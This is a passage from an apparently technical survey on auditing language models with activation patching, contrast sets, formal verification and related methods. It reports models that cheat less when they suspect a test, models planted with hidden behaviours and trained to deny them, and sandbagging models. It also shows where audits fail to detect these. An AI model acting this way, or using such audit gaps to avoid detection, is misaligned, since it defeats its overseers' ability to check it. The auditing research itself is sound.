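Suppose that some mechanism switches on whenever the model considers the possibility that it is being tested, whether or not it believes this, and that this happens on 96 per cent of prompts. The mechanism would then be on for one prompt and off for the other in 2 × 0.96 × 0.04, or about 8 per cent, of independently drawn pairs. An audit with 300 random pairs would include about 23 such pairs, though the two prompts in each would also differ in many other ways. An audit with matched pairs might include none, because swapping two names leaves every sign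 of a test in place.

Some evidence suggests that this factor affects what models do. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line at the start of the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but prompts with and without this line would make a natural contrast family. Someone with access to the model's weights could patch between them to look for the components responsible.

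Anthropic found similar evidence when it examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. Its investigators linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's published report includes little information about how that awareness changes behaviour, or by how much.

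A contrast also needs prompts that don't look like tests, and these are harder to make. AISI built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often in this simulation than with a standard auditing tool. An auditor who uses such prompts should check that the two sides of the contrast differ in how often the model suspects a test.

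### Mechanisms that need several features at once

A contrast set can vary every factor separately and still miss a mechanism that responds only to a combination. Suppose each feature is present in half of all prompts, independently of the others. A mechanism that requires k specific features together is then active in one prompt in 2ᵏ.

| Features needed together | Share of random prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
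|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

The last column is roughly three times the rarity, by the rule of three. Real features are seldom present in half of prompts. If each occurs in one prompt in ten, a combination of just three occurs in only one prompt in 1,000. But a combination is more common than this if its features tend to occur together.

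Finding the first prompt that switches the mechanism on takes most of the effort. Once an auditor has a prompt with all ten features, removing any one of them switches the mechanism off, so ten contrasts are enough to identify the features it depends on. An auditor who tries a prompt with nine of the ten can't tell that it is close, unless some component responds to part of the combination and the auditor happens to measure that component.

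### Covering arrays

Software testers have a similar problem with programs that have many settings. Trying every combination of ten on/off settings takes 1,024 runs. But many bugs depend on only one or two settings, so testers often use a covering array, a short list of runs that includes every combination of any two settings. For ten settings, six runs are enough:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
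|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In any two columns, each of the four combinations (0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1) appears in at least one run. The first run has a 0 in every column, which gives 0 and 0. Each column has a 1 in a different set of three of the other five runs, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets share at least one run, which gives 1 and 1. Each set also includes a run that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations.

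The number of runs grows slowly with the number of factors. The same construction covers all pairs among 1,000 factors in 14 runs. Covering every combination of three out of ten factors takes 12 runs.

If an auditor sets all ten factors at random, 29 prompts have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering every pair. The array cuts that number by a factor of about five, a much smaller reduction than the comparison with 1,024 runs suggests. Most of the benefit comes from setting the factors deliberately instead of relying on natural prompts, since a feature that occurs in one natural prompt in 1,000 can then appear in half the prompts.

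The six runs don't cover all larger combinations. Factors 1, 6 and 9 are never all 1 in the same run, so a mechanism that needs all three would never turn on. No run has more than six factors set to 1, so the mechanism that needs ten would never turn on either.

Patching needs pairs of prompts, but each run is a single prompt. The auditor can make pairs by changing one factor at a time in each of the six prompts, which gives 60 contrasts. Any mechanism that needs two features together is active in at least one of the six prompts, and removing either feature switches it off. The auditor could instead use run 1 as the corrupted input for each of the other five. That takes only five contrasts, but each changes six factors at once, so an effect wouldn't show which of them matter.

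This approach assumes that the auditor knows the factors in advance, since a covering array doesn't guarantee coverage of a factor nobody listed. The auditor must also be able to set each factor without changing the others, which isn't always possible in text. For example, a prompt can't easily be both a single word and a polite request. An edit meant to remove a feature must remove every sign of it that the model can detect, not just one. And because some combinations appear in only one run, the test must be sensitive enough to detect a mechanism from a single run. If sensitivity is low, the auditor should write many different prompts for each row.

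A covering array gives no statistical bound because its rows aren't random draws. An audit can use an array to test the combinations people have thought of and random draws to get the bound.

### How many environments separate a cause from a correlate?

Patching shows that a component affects the output under a contrast, but not which feature of the text the component responds to. If all the prompts that mention a test are also longer than the others, a component that tracks length will look like one that detects tests. Mueller found a possible case of this in the circuit that continues numbered lists. The circuit included features that respond to numbers inside citations, but the prompts contained many citations, so these features may reflect the data more than the general behaviour.

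Researchers in causal inference have asked how many environments are needed to tell causes from features that merely accompany them. An environment here is a dataset collected under particular conditions. The cause has the same relationship with the outcome in every environment, while the relationships of the correlates vary. In this invented example, the numbers show how strongly two correlates go with the outcome:

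| Environment | First correlate | Second correlate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After two environments, each correlate looks unstable alone, but their sum looks as stable as a real cause. The sum's instability appears only in the third environment. The same problem can arise with any number of correlates, because a misleading combination has to satisfy only one equation per environment. With d correlates and no more than d environments, some combination generally satisfies every equation.

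Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a result of this kind in 2021 for invariant risk minimisation, a training method intended to make models rely on causes. In their linear setting, the method can fail unless there are more environments than correlated features. They assumed unlimited data within each environment, so more examples from the same environments can't make up for having too few environments.

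Researchers need far fewer environments when they can choose what to change. In 2005, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines showed that if each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to work out all the causal relations among N variables, and in the worst case that many are necessary. For 1,000 variables, that is about 11 experiments, whereas randomising one variable at a time can take 999. The result assumes no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no biased selection of data.

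An auditor's position is between these two. Auditors can write and edit prompts, which is closer to running experiments than to collecting environments. But an edit to a text rarely changes only one feature, no list of the features a language model uses is complete, and the networks aren't linear. So neither formula gives the number of contrast families an audit needs. That number still depends on how many features change together, and families in which those features change together are of little use. For example, to find out whether a component detects tests or long prompts, an auditor needs long prompts that don't look like tests and short ones that do.

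Because patching changes a component directly, an auditor can learn from a single environment that the component affects the output on the prompts tested. The auditor needs several environments to work out what the component represents.

### The limit on variety

The less two paired prompts have in common, the more likely patching is to create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. So even if more variety is better, pairing prompts that have nothing in common may not be best.

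Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are unavoidable in a simple setting. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. One prompt produces the activations (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Patching the first neuron from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough pairs, the same thing happens for every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the neurons' axes, in which any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the others.

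Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three commonly used methods, including one that patches learned directions instead of single neurons. In each case the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods, because the unusual part of an activation does no harm if it has no effect on the later layers.

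It does matter if the unusual state activates something that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network to demonstrate this. Its score is the sum of three units, and a score above zero means the input belongs to class A. The intervention shifts class-B activations by the average difference between the two classes:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
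| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs now count as A, but for the first kind of B, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. The experiment therefore appears to confirm that the shift captures what makes an input A, even though the network gives the expected answer for that input by a route it never normally uses.

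An intervention's side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class and a context signal, the same shifted input gave the expected answer while the signal was below 0.75. Above that, the network switched to the third class, although natural inputs never cause this switch when the signal is below 1. An auditor who tested only weak signals would conclude that the intervention had no side effects. Finding all such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible. Grant and colleagues recommend testing several contexts and reporting how far the patched activations are from natural ones.

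*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a patching library for reward models that now includes this check. The library measures how far each patched activation lies from a distribution fitted to clean data. It flags the distant ones, calling them harmless if they have little effect on the output and pernicious if they have a large one. The distance is useful to know, but the labels are less reliable. The hidden change in the previous example has no effect on the answer in most contexts, so the library could label it harmless. It could also label a real mechanism pernicious because the mechanism has a large effect and the two prompts were very different.

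Another approach is to keep the patched activations closer to natural ones from the start, which Grant and colleagues did by penalizing the distance between them when learning which directions to patch. In a language model based on Llama, small penalties reduced this distance with no loss of accuracy. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut one measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance makes hidden routes less likely but can't rule them out.

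These results favour contrast sets that are varied overall but pair each prompt with a similar one. A hundred families that each change one thing, in clean prompts on many subjects, can cover a wide range without any badly mismatched pair. The 60 one-factor edits from the covering array also have this form. Random pairs can still reveal factors that nobody thought to edit, but an effect that appears only with them needs checking on closer pairs. Even close pairs can create unnatural states, as the disc example shows, but they usually move activations less.

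### What exposed planted behaviours

Researchers can test how much variety matters by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such test. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

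None of these tools was activation patching, so the results don't give patching's sensitivity. They do show which inputs brought the behaviours out, and patching depends on that as well. These are the average success rates with different sources of input:

| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from 106 standard audit scenarios | 30.9% |
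| Chat, plus varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second language model wrote many different inputs and ran them all. When the agent had the same three techniques but had to write its own inputs, success stayed at about 35 per cent, partly because the agent hardly used the techniques. For instance, it never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available.

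The standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, which Sheshadri and colleagues think limited their usefulness. With these scenarios, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But its success on models that withhold information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read the transcripts asked the models only about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to check ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. Thorough material on one area can evidently discourage an auditor from looking elsewhere.

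One behaviour closely matches the problem of a constant factor. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that examined the models' internals helped. Most of those tools read activations on 50 generic prompts, and if no user in those prompts worked at Anthropic, the tools presumably had nothing to find. Asking the models to write the user's side of a conversation worked. The models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies. It then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on models trained on documents describing it, and in 14 of 16 on models trained on example conversations.

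Generic prompts sometimes work. Other models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which picked up features related to AI governance when applied to the generic prompts. Training may have left traces that were visible even when the behaviour was absent. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

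Varied inputs also stopped helping on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So an auditor who has tried many kinds of input still can't assume that the search would have succeeded.

Smaller audits have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a planted objective in a 2025 study, but that querying was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). The team that built those models could also choose the tests on which they would underperform. This is much harder to audit than a fixed list of behaviours, because the team was choosing inputs to defeat the auditors. *Audit tools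 of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour automated auditors elicit from a coding agent can also depend on the background material the auditors receive, such as transcripts or a codebase.

Planted behaviours are useful for measuring sensitivity only if the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models on prompts designed to trigger their behaviours. It required the behaviour to appear more than half the time and clearly more often than in an ordinary model. Only seven models passed. If an auditor fails to find the behaviour in one of the other six, the cause may be failed planting rather than the choice of contrasts.

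*How to train your model organism* (2026) also recommends measuring the behaviour on prompts with the trigger removed. A model that was supposed to flatter only Anthropic researchers might have learned to flatter everyone. It would pass a test on prompts with the trigger, but removing the trigger would not change its behaviour. An auditor who used this model to estimate sensitivity would count a miss on every contrast between prompts with and without the trigger, although there was no trigger mechanism to detect.

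## Can a result hold for contrasts that were never tried?

A random sample of contrasts can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. For stronger support, researchers can try to prove that a result holds throughout a region of inputs, search for a contrast where it fails, or ask an opponent to argue against it.

### Proving a circuit faithful throughout a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image-processing networks and prove guarantees about them. Their fullest guarantee comes down to this:

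|C(x, x′) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z and every x′ in Z′

M(x) is the full model's output on the clean input x. C(x, x′) is the circuit's output on x when everything outside the circuit takes its activations from x′. The tolerance δ is the largest difference between these outputs that the researcher will accept. Z and Z′ are regions that contain infinitely many inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most 0.01 in each pixel. Two narrower guarantees are input robustness, which varies x and keeps the patched activations fixed, and patching robustness, which varies x′ and keeps x fixed.

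Suppose N and T in the toy model can take any value from 0 to 1, and we test the circuit {A, C}, which leaves out B = 2T. The circuit's error is 2T′ − 2T, where T′ is the value of T on the corrupted input. If T lies between 0.9 and 1 and T′ between 0.8 and 1, the error lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so the guarantee holds with δ = 0.4. It covers the infinitely many contrasts in these ranges, but not contrasts with T′ = 0, where the error can reach −2.

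A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces that output. For the full guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join three copies of the model into one network. The first runs on x′ and supplies the patched activations, the second runs the full model on x, and the third runs the circuit on x. The forbidden output is a difference of more than δ between the outputs of the second and third copies.

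Verifiers calculate the range of values each part can take, and these ranges easily become too wide. In the toy example, suppose a verifier calculates each component's range separately, adds the ranges up for the circuit and for the model, and subtracts one total from the other. It gets a largest error of 4.5 instead of 0.4 because it ignores that the circuit and the model share the same N and T. Better verifiers track such connections and split hard problems into smaller cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so Hadad and colleagues generally stopped each query after 45 seconds.

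To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. A removal stands only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds. These are their results for patching robustness, compared with circuits found by mean ablation:

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size, mean ablation | Circuit size, proof | Mean-ablation circuits that pass the verifier | Time to find a proved circuit |
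|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 63% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 56% | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 41% | 48 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 33% | 90 minutes |

Mean ablation took a fraction of a second. The proved circuits are about the same size and all pass, but the one for photographs keeps 91 per cent of the network. The pass rates also exclude checks that timed out, including 31 per cent of those for photographs.

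The comparison favours proof less than it seems to, because the method that needs less computation tested each circuit on only three images and drew no samples from the region around them. In the input-robustness experiment, circuits found this way passed between 10 and 47 per cent of the time. These results show that agreement on three images doesn't guarantee agreement nearby, but they don't show how well a few thousand random samples from the region would have done.

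The regions are also tiny. In the patching experiments, Z′ surrounds the clean image, and pixels change by at most 0.005 to 0.03, depending on the task. The corrupted input is therefore nearly identical to the clean one, rather than a picture of a different digit. The definition allows wider regions, but they are harder to cover. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit on input changes from 0.01 to 0.05 for digits, the average proved circuit grew from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons.

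Their work on blocking sets may be more useful to an auditor. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit includes at least one. In the earlier example, where a model needs edge K and at least one of P and Q, the smallest blocking sets are K alone and the pair P and Q. The smallest circuits are therefore K with P and K with Q. An auditor can tell that disabling P alone won't stop the behaviour from the blocking sets, but not from either circuit by itself. But finding blocking sets means testing a great many groups. Even in the digit network, checking groups of up to three neurons took thousands of queries per image.

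### What proofs cover in language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, work with pretrained language models but prove a narrower kind of result. They test whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when every number in the prompt's embeddings changes slightly. Wang and colleagues had classified heads 0.1 and 0.10, both in the first layer of GPT-2 small, as detectors of repeated names. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, head 0.10 provably kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, but head 0.1 did so on only one.

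However, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The region around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt, and a prompt with "Mary" in place of "John" is far outside it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build regions from reworded sentences instead. They replace words with synonyms, record the resulting activations at one layer and include every point between those activations. They then bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from GPT-2's real activations in that region. Researchers often use the autoencoder's features as the components they patch, so the size of this error matters for patching. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proved error bound at layer 6 by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features on the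 original sentence provably remained. Ladner and Althoff think the model is partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time.

These proofs treat each layer separately. Joining them requires the region at each layer to contain everything the previous layer can produce, but the region at layer 6 was about five times too small. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) altered the model to make proof possible, so the proofs apply only to the altered model. At GPT-2 scale, Somani removed a normalisation step and replaced the retained attention heads with short programs. A circuit for closing quotation marks then passed with three edges, but one for matching brackets was exact only with all 144 heads.

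An auditor of a large language model therefore can't yet prove that a circuit is faithful across a contrast family unless the family is small enough to test in full. If "swap the two names" can generate only 10,000 pairs, testing all of them shows whether the circuit is faithful across that family.

### Compact proofs

A compact proof shows that a model's accuracy over a whole set of inputs is at least a certain figure. Running the model on every input would give the exact accuracy, but there are usually too many inputs. Even four numbers with 64 possible values each give 16.8 million inputs.

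The method uses an explanation of the model to shorten the calculation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn the explanation into a program that reads the model's weights and returns a worst-case bound on performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the approach on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. If a head always attends to the largest number, the program can skip most combinations of the smaller ones. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter proof, so the bound and the proof's length also measure how good the explanation is.

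The main obstacle is what that paper calls compounding structureless errors. An explanation is never exact, and each approximation in it leaves a small error with no pattern. A worst-case proof has to assume that all these errors have the same sign. A hundred errors of 0.1 could then add up to 10, although with random signs their total would typically be about 1.

People also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses a single set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. The proof bounds the reconstruction error layer by layer:

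error at this layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 at every layer, an error of 0.01 at the first layer could grow to about 20 by the twelfth, even if the later layers added no new errors.

In a small model that writes children's stories, the method gives an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron, so the paper also describes crosscoders trained to avoid such interactions. With these crosscoders, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, up from 10 per cent. This should make proofs easier, but according to the paper the procedure isn't yet practical for large models, so an auditor can't use it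 to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a large language model.

### Searching for the worst contrast

A search uses the result of each contrast to choose the next. It needs a score to maximise, such as the divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. A program can start with one pair of prompts, try replacing each word, keep the replacement that raises the score most, and repeat until no replacement raises it. It then starts again from another pair. If the program can change the embeddings directly, it can use gradients to find which direction raises the score fastest.

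In the toy model, the circuit {A, C} has an error of size 2(1 − T′) when T = 1. A search that starts at T′ = 0.9 finds an error of 0.2. Every step towards 0 makes the error larger, so the search soon reaches the worst case, an error of 2 at T′ = 0.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found their worst cases among random pairs, but they also suggest using worst-case measures in circuit discovery. An algorithm could keep an edge if removing it made the circuit fail badly on any known contrast. Researchers could then search for new failures, add them to the contrast set and rebuild the circuit.

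One confirmed failure disproves the claim that a circuit works on every contrast in a family, no matter how the researcher found the failure. But the contrast has to belong to the family. A search that changes embeddings freely can end at a point that no text produces, and a failure there may be weak evidence about real prompts. One failure also does not disprove the weaker claim that the circuit works on 99 per cent of contrasts.

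An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. The rule of three requires independent random draws, and the steps of a search are neither independent nor random. So 10,000 failed attempts don't give a bound of 0.03 per cent. The search may also have had nothing to guide it, for example if the mechanism responds only when ten features occur together.

Bounding the error for untried contrasts requires a further assumption. If the error can't change by more than a known amount per unit of distance, checking a fine enough grid of points would also bound the error between them. But a single token's embedding in GPT-2 small contains 768 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each has about 10²³¹ points. A more practical option is to plant failures and measure how often the search finds them, but the result applies only to failures at least as easy to find as the planted ones.

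Running a search and a verifier on the same region shows how much remains undecided. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did this for the stability of attention. This table splits their results into three groups:

| Model and layer | Largest change | Proved stable | Search found a change of target | Undecided | Verifier's time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.7 seconds |
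| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 21.9% | 30.2% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 9.1% | 49.8% | 45 minutes |

In GPT-2 medium, neither method could settle half the cases, even though the region was smaller. Some results in the "proved" column also aren't strict proofs, because beyond the first layer Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate one error term by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor.

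An auditor with access to a large language model's activations can already search for contrasts that break a claim. The auditor can publish any that turn up, and others can rerun them. If the search finds none, the auditor can report the method, the number of attempts and how often the search found planted failures, but not a limit on how often the claim fails.

### Letting an opponent add to the hypothesis

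Redwood Research had hoped that causal scrubbing could check explanations the way a proof checker checks mathematical proofs. It concluded that this was probably impossible, because an efficient test is unlikely to reject every false explanation. It came to see explanations as defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn an explanation that is reasonable on present evidence.

The team therefore suggested having an opponent add true or false details to a proposed hypothesis. If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

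The two sides need a way to combine their hypotheses, which Redwood Research calls a join. The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses do, because each node of the combined interpretation stores the values from both.

In the earlier example with a heuristic and an inhibitor, a hypothesis that mentioned only the heuristic scored 1.5, the same as the model. If an opponent adds that the inhibitor is active exactly when the heuristic is, the algorithm can no longer pair an active heuristic with an inactive inhibitor, and the score falls to 1. The fall shows that the effects of two omissions had offset each other. In the guessing game, an opponent can add that the output depends on the mode. HARD inputs can then replace only other HARD inputs, and the score drops from 2.625 to 0.25, the model's true score.

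The check can miss a false hypothesis because it still relies on an average. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives an example where every answer is 2 too high and the false hypothesis ignores the last number. Scrubbing doesn't change that number's average, so the average error stays at 2 whichever swaps the opponent rules out. A search for the single worst swap would find an error of 4, but this stricter test could also reject a good explanation because of random interference in one case.

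The proposal remains unfinished because the two sides may describe the model in incompatible ways. Causal scrubbing allows rewrites that leave the output unchanged, so one side might write the toy model as 3N + 2T + (N − T) and the other as 4N + T. The first side can propose replacing N − T with its value on another input, but no single part of the second version corresponds to N − T. The join needs both hypotheses to use the same graph, and Redwood Research had no general way to merge two that don't. Forbidding rewrites would avoid the problem, but the team considered rewrites very important in practice.

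It also had no good way to reward specific explanations over vague ones, or to ensure that people could understand the result. For a large language model today, an auditor can invite opponents to attack a hypothesis that both sides express in the same graph, and report how far the score moved. A small change is reassuring only to the extent that the opponents were skilled and persistent.

### Estimating without sampling

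Redwood Research credited most of these ideas to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC has since turned to the related problem of estimating a model's behaviour from an explanation of its structure. The explanation is input to an algorithm, so people don't have to understand it.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophic output that occurs only when three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, hold at once. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total.

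An estimate like this could cover contrasts that nobody has run, but it isn't a bound. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. An opponent who pointed out this connection would change the estimate, just as an added detail can change a causal scrubbing score.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets such an algorithm do at least as well as random sampling in the same time. The algorithm has to use the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs tested are typical. Suppose a simple analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Random sampling would give an estimate near 1. Such an algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs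 and 0 for the rest, until something in the explanation justified a different value. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on all networks to do much better than sampling on trained ones, because they have more structure to use.

The results so far are for simpler networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, reports that methods using a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling. The team then moved to MLPs with random weights, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. When the layers are wide, it is considerably more accurate than sampling.

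*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks among the unsolved cases, along with very deep and very narrow ones. It also lists input distributions that researchers can sample from but can't write as a formula, which include most contrast families made of real text. ARC wants to eventually build an estimator that stays accurate against adversaries, so that developers can train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. For now, an auditor who wants to know how often a large language model fails across a contrast family has to sample from that family.

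## What does it cost in computation?

Scoring every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, on 100 pairs from each of 20 contrast families, takes about 65 million runs of the model. A gradient approximation takes the equivalent of about 8,000 runs. Most audits will have to use approximate scores at some stage, so auditors need to know where those scores are inaccurate.

### Counting passes

A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt. Exact scoring takes 2 × edges × samples forward passes, according to Méloux and colleagues, because each score compares a patched run with an unpatched one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Scoring every edge on a family of 100 pairs therefore takes about 6.5 million passes, and 20 such families take about 130 million.

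The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because every component sends an edge to every later one. Counted the same way, GPT-2 XL has about 2.2 million edges, and each pass takes about 12 times as much computation. Patching single neurons can take even more computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on one 1,024-token prompt.

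Caching removes about half the passes. The clean and corrupted runs are the same for every edge, so the researcher needs each only once per pair and can use the corrupted run's stored activations for every patch. That leaves 32,491 patched runs and two unpatched ones per pair, or 65 million passes for the 20 families. If all the families edit the same 100 clean prompts, the researcher can also reuse the clean runs across families, but this saves very little because nearly all the passes are patched.

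Each patched run computes something different, so patched runs can't be shared, but they can be shortened. Because nothing changes before the layer where the edge ends, a run can start there from stored activations. In GPT-2 small, an average patched run then covers between four and five of the 12 layers.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with an estimate:

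estimated effect = (activation on x′ − activation on x) × gradient of Y at x

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure Y changes when the activation changes slightly. A backward pass, which works from the output back to the input, calculates the gradients for all activations at once. It takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the method to edges. It scores every edge using one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the clean prompt. This is possible because a component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so all the edges that end at that input have the same gradient. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and 445 places where an edge can end. Multiplying the 157 activation differences by the 445 gradients, wherever an edge exists, gives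 all 32,491 scores.

The gradient depends only on the clean prompt and the output measure. Families that share both can share the backward pass, so 20 families built on the same 100 clean prompts need only 2,100 forward passes and 100 backward passes. But because the method treats the output as linear in the activation, averaging its signed scores over many corrupted inputs gives the same result as applying it once to their average activation. The averaged score therefore can't distinguish resampling from mean ablation.

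### Following the gradient along a path

A linear estimate is exact in the toy model, where the output is a sum, but it fails when the output is a². If a is 0 on the clean input and 1 on the corrupted one, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at a = 0 is 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. Hanna and colleagues blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in five steps and compute the gradient at each blend. If a rises evenly from 0 to 1, the five gradients average 0.8, so the estimated effect is 0.8.

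The method gives each step the same weight, although an activation may change much more in one step than in another. The conductance method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2026, CEAP, instead multiplies each gradient by the activation's actual change in that step. Suppose two components each go from 0 to 1 in two steps, and the output adds their contributions:

| Component | Activation after each step | Gradient in each step | True change in output | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
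|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 0.2, then 1 | 5, then 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Steady | 0.5, then 1 | 2, then 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Integrated gradients rank the uneven component first, although the steady one has the larger effect. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components correctly by effect when the output is a sum of separate branches, while integrated gradients can rank them wrongly.

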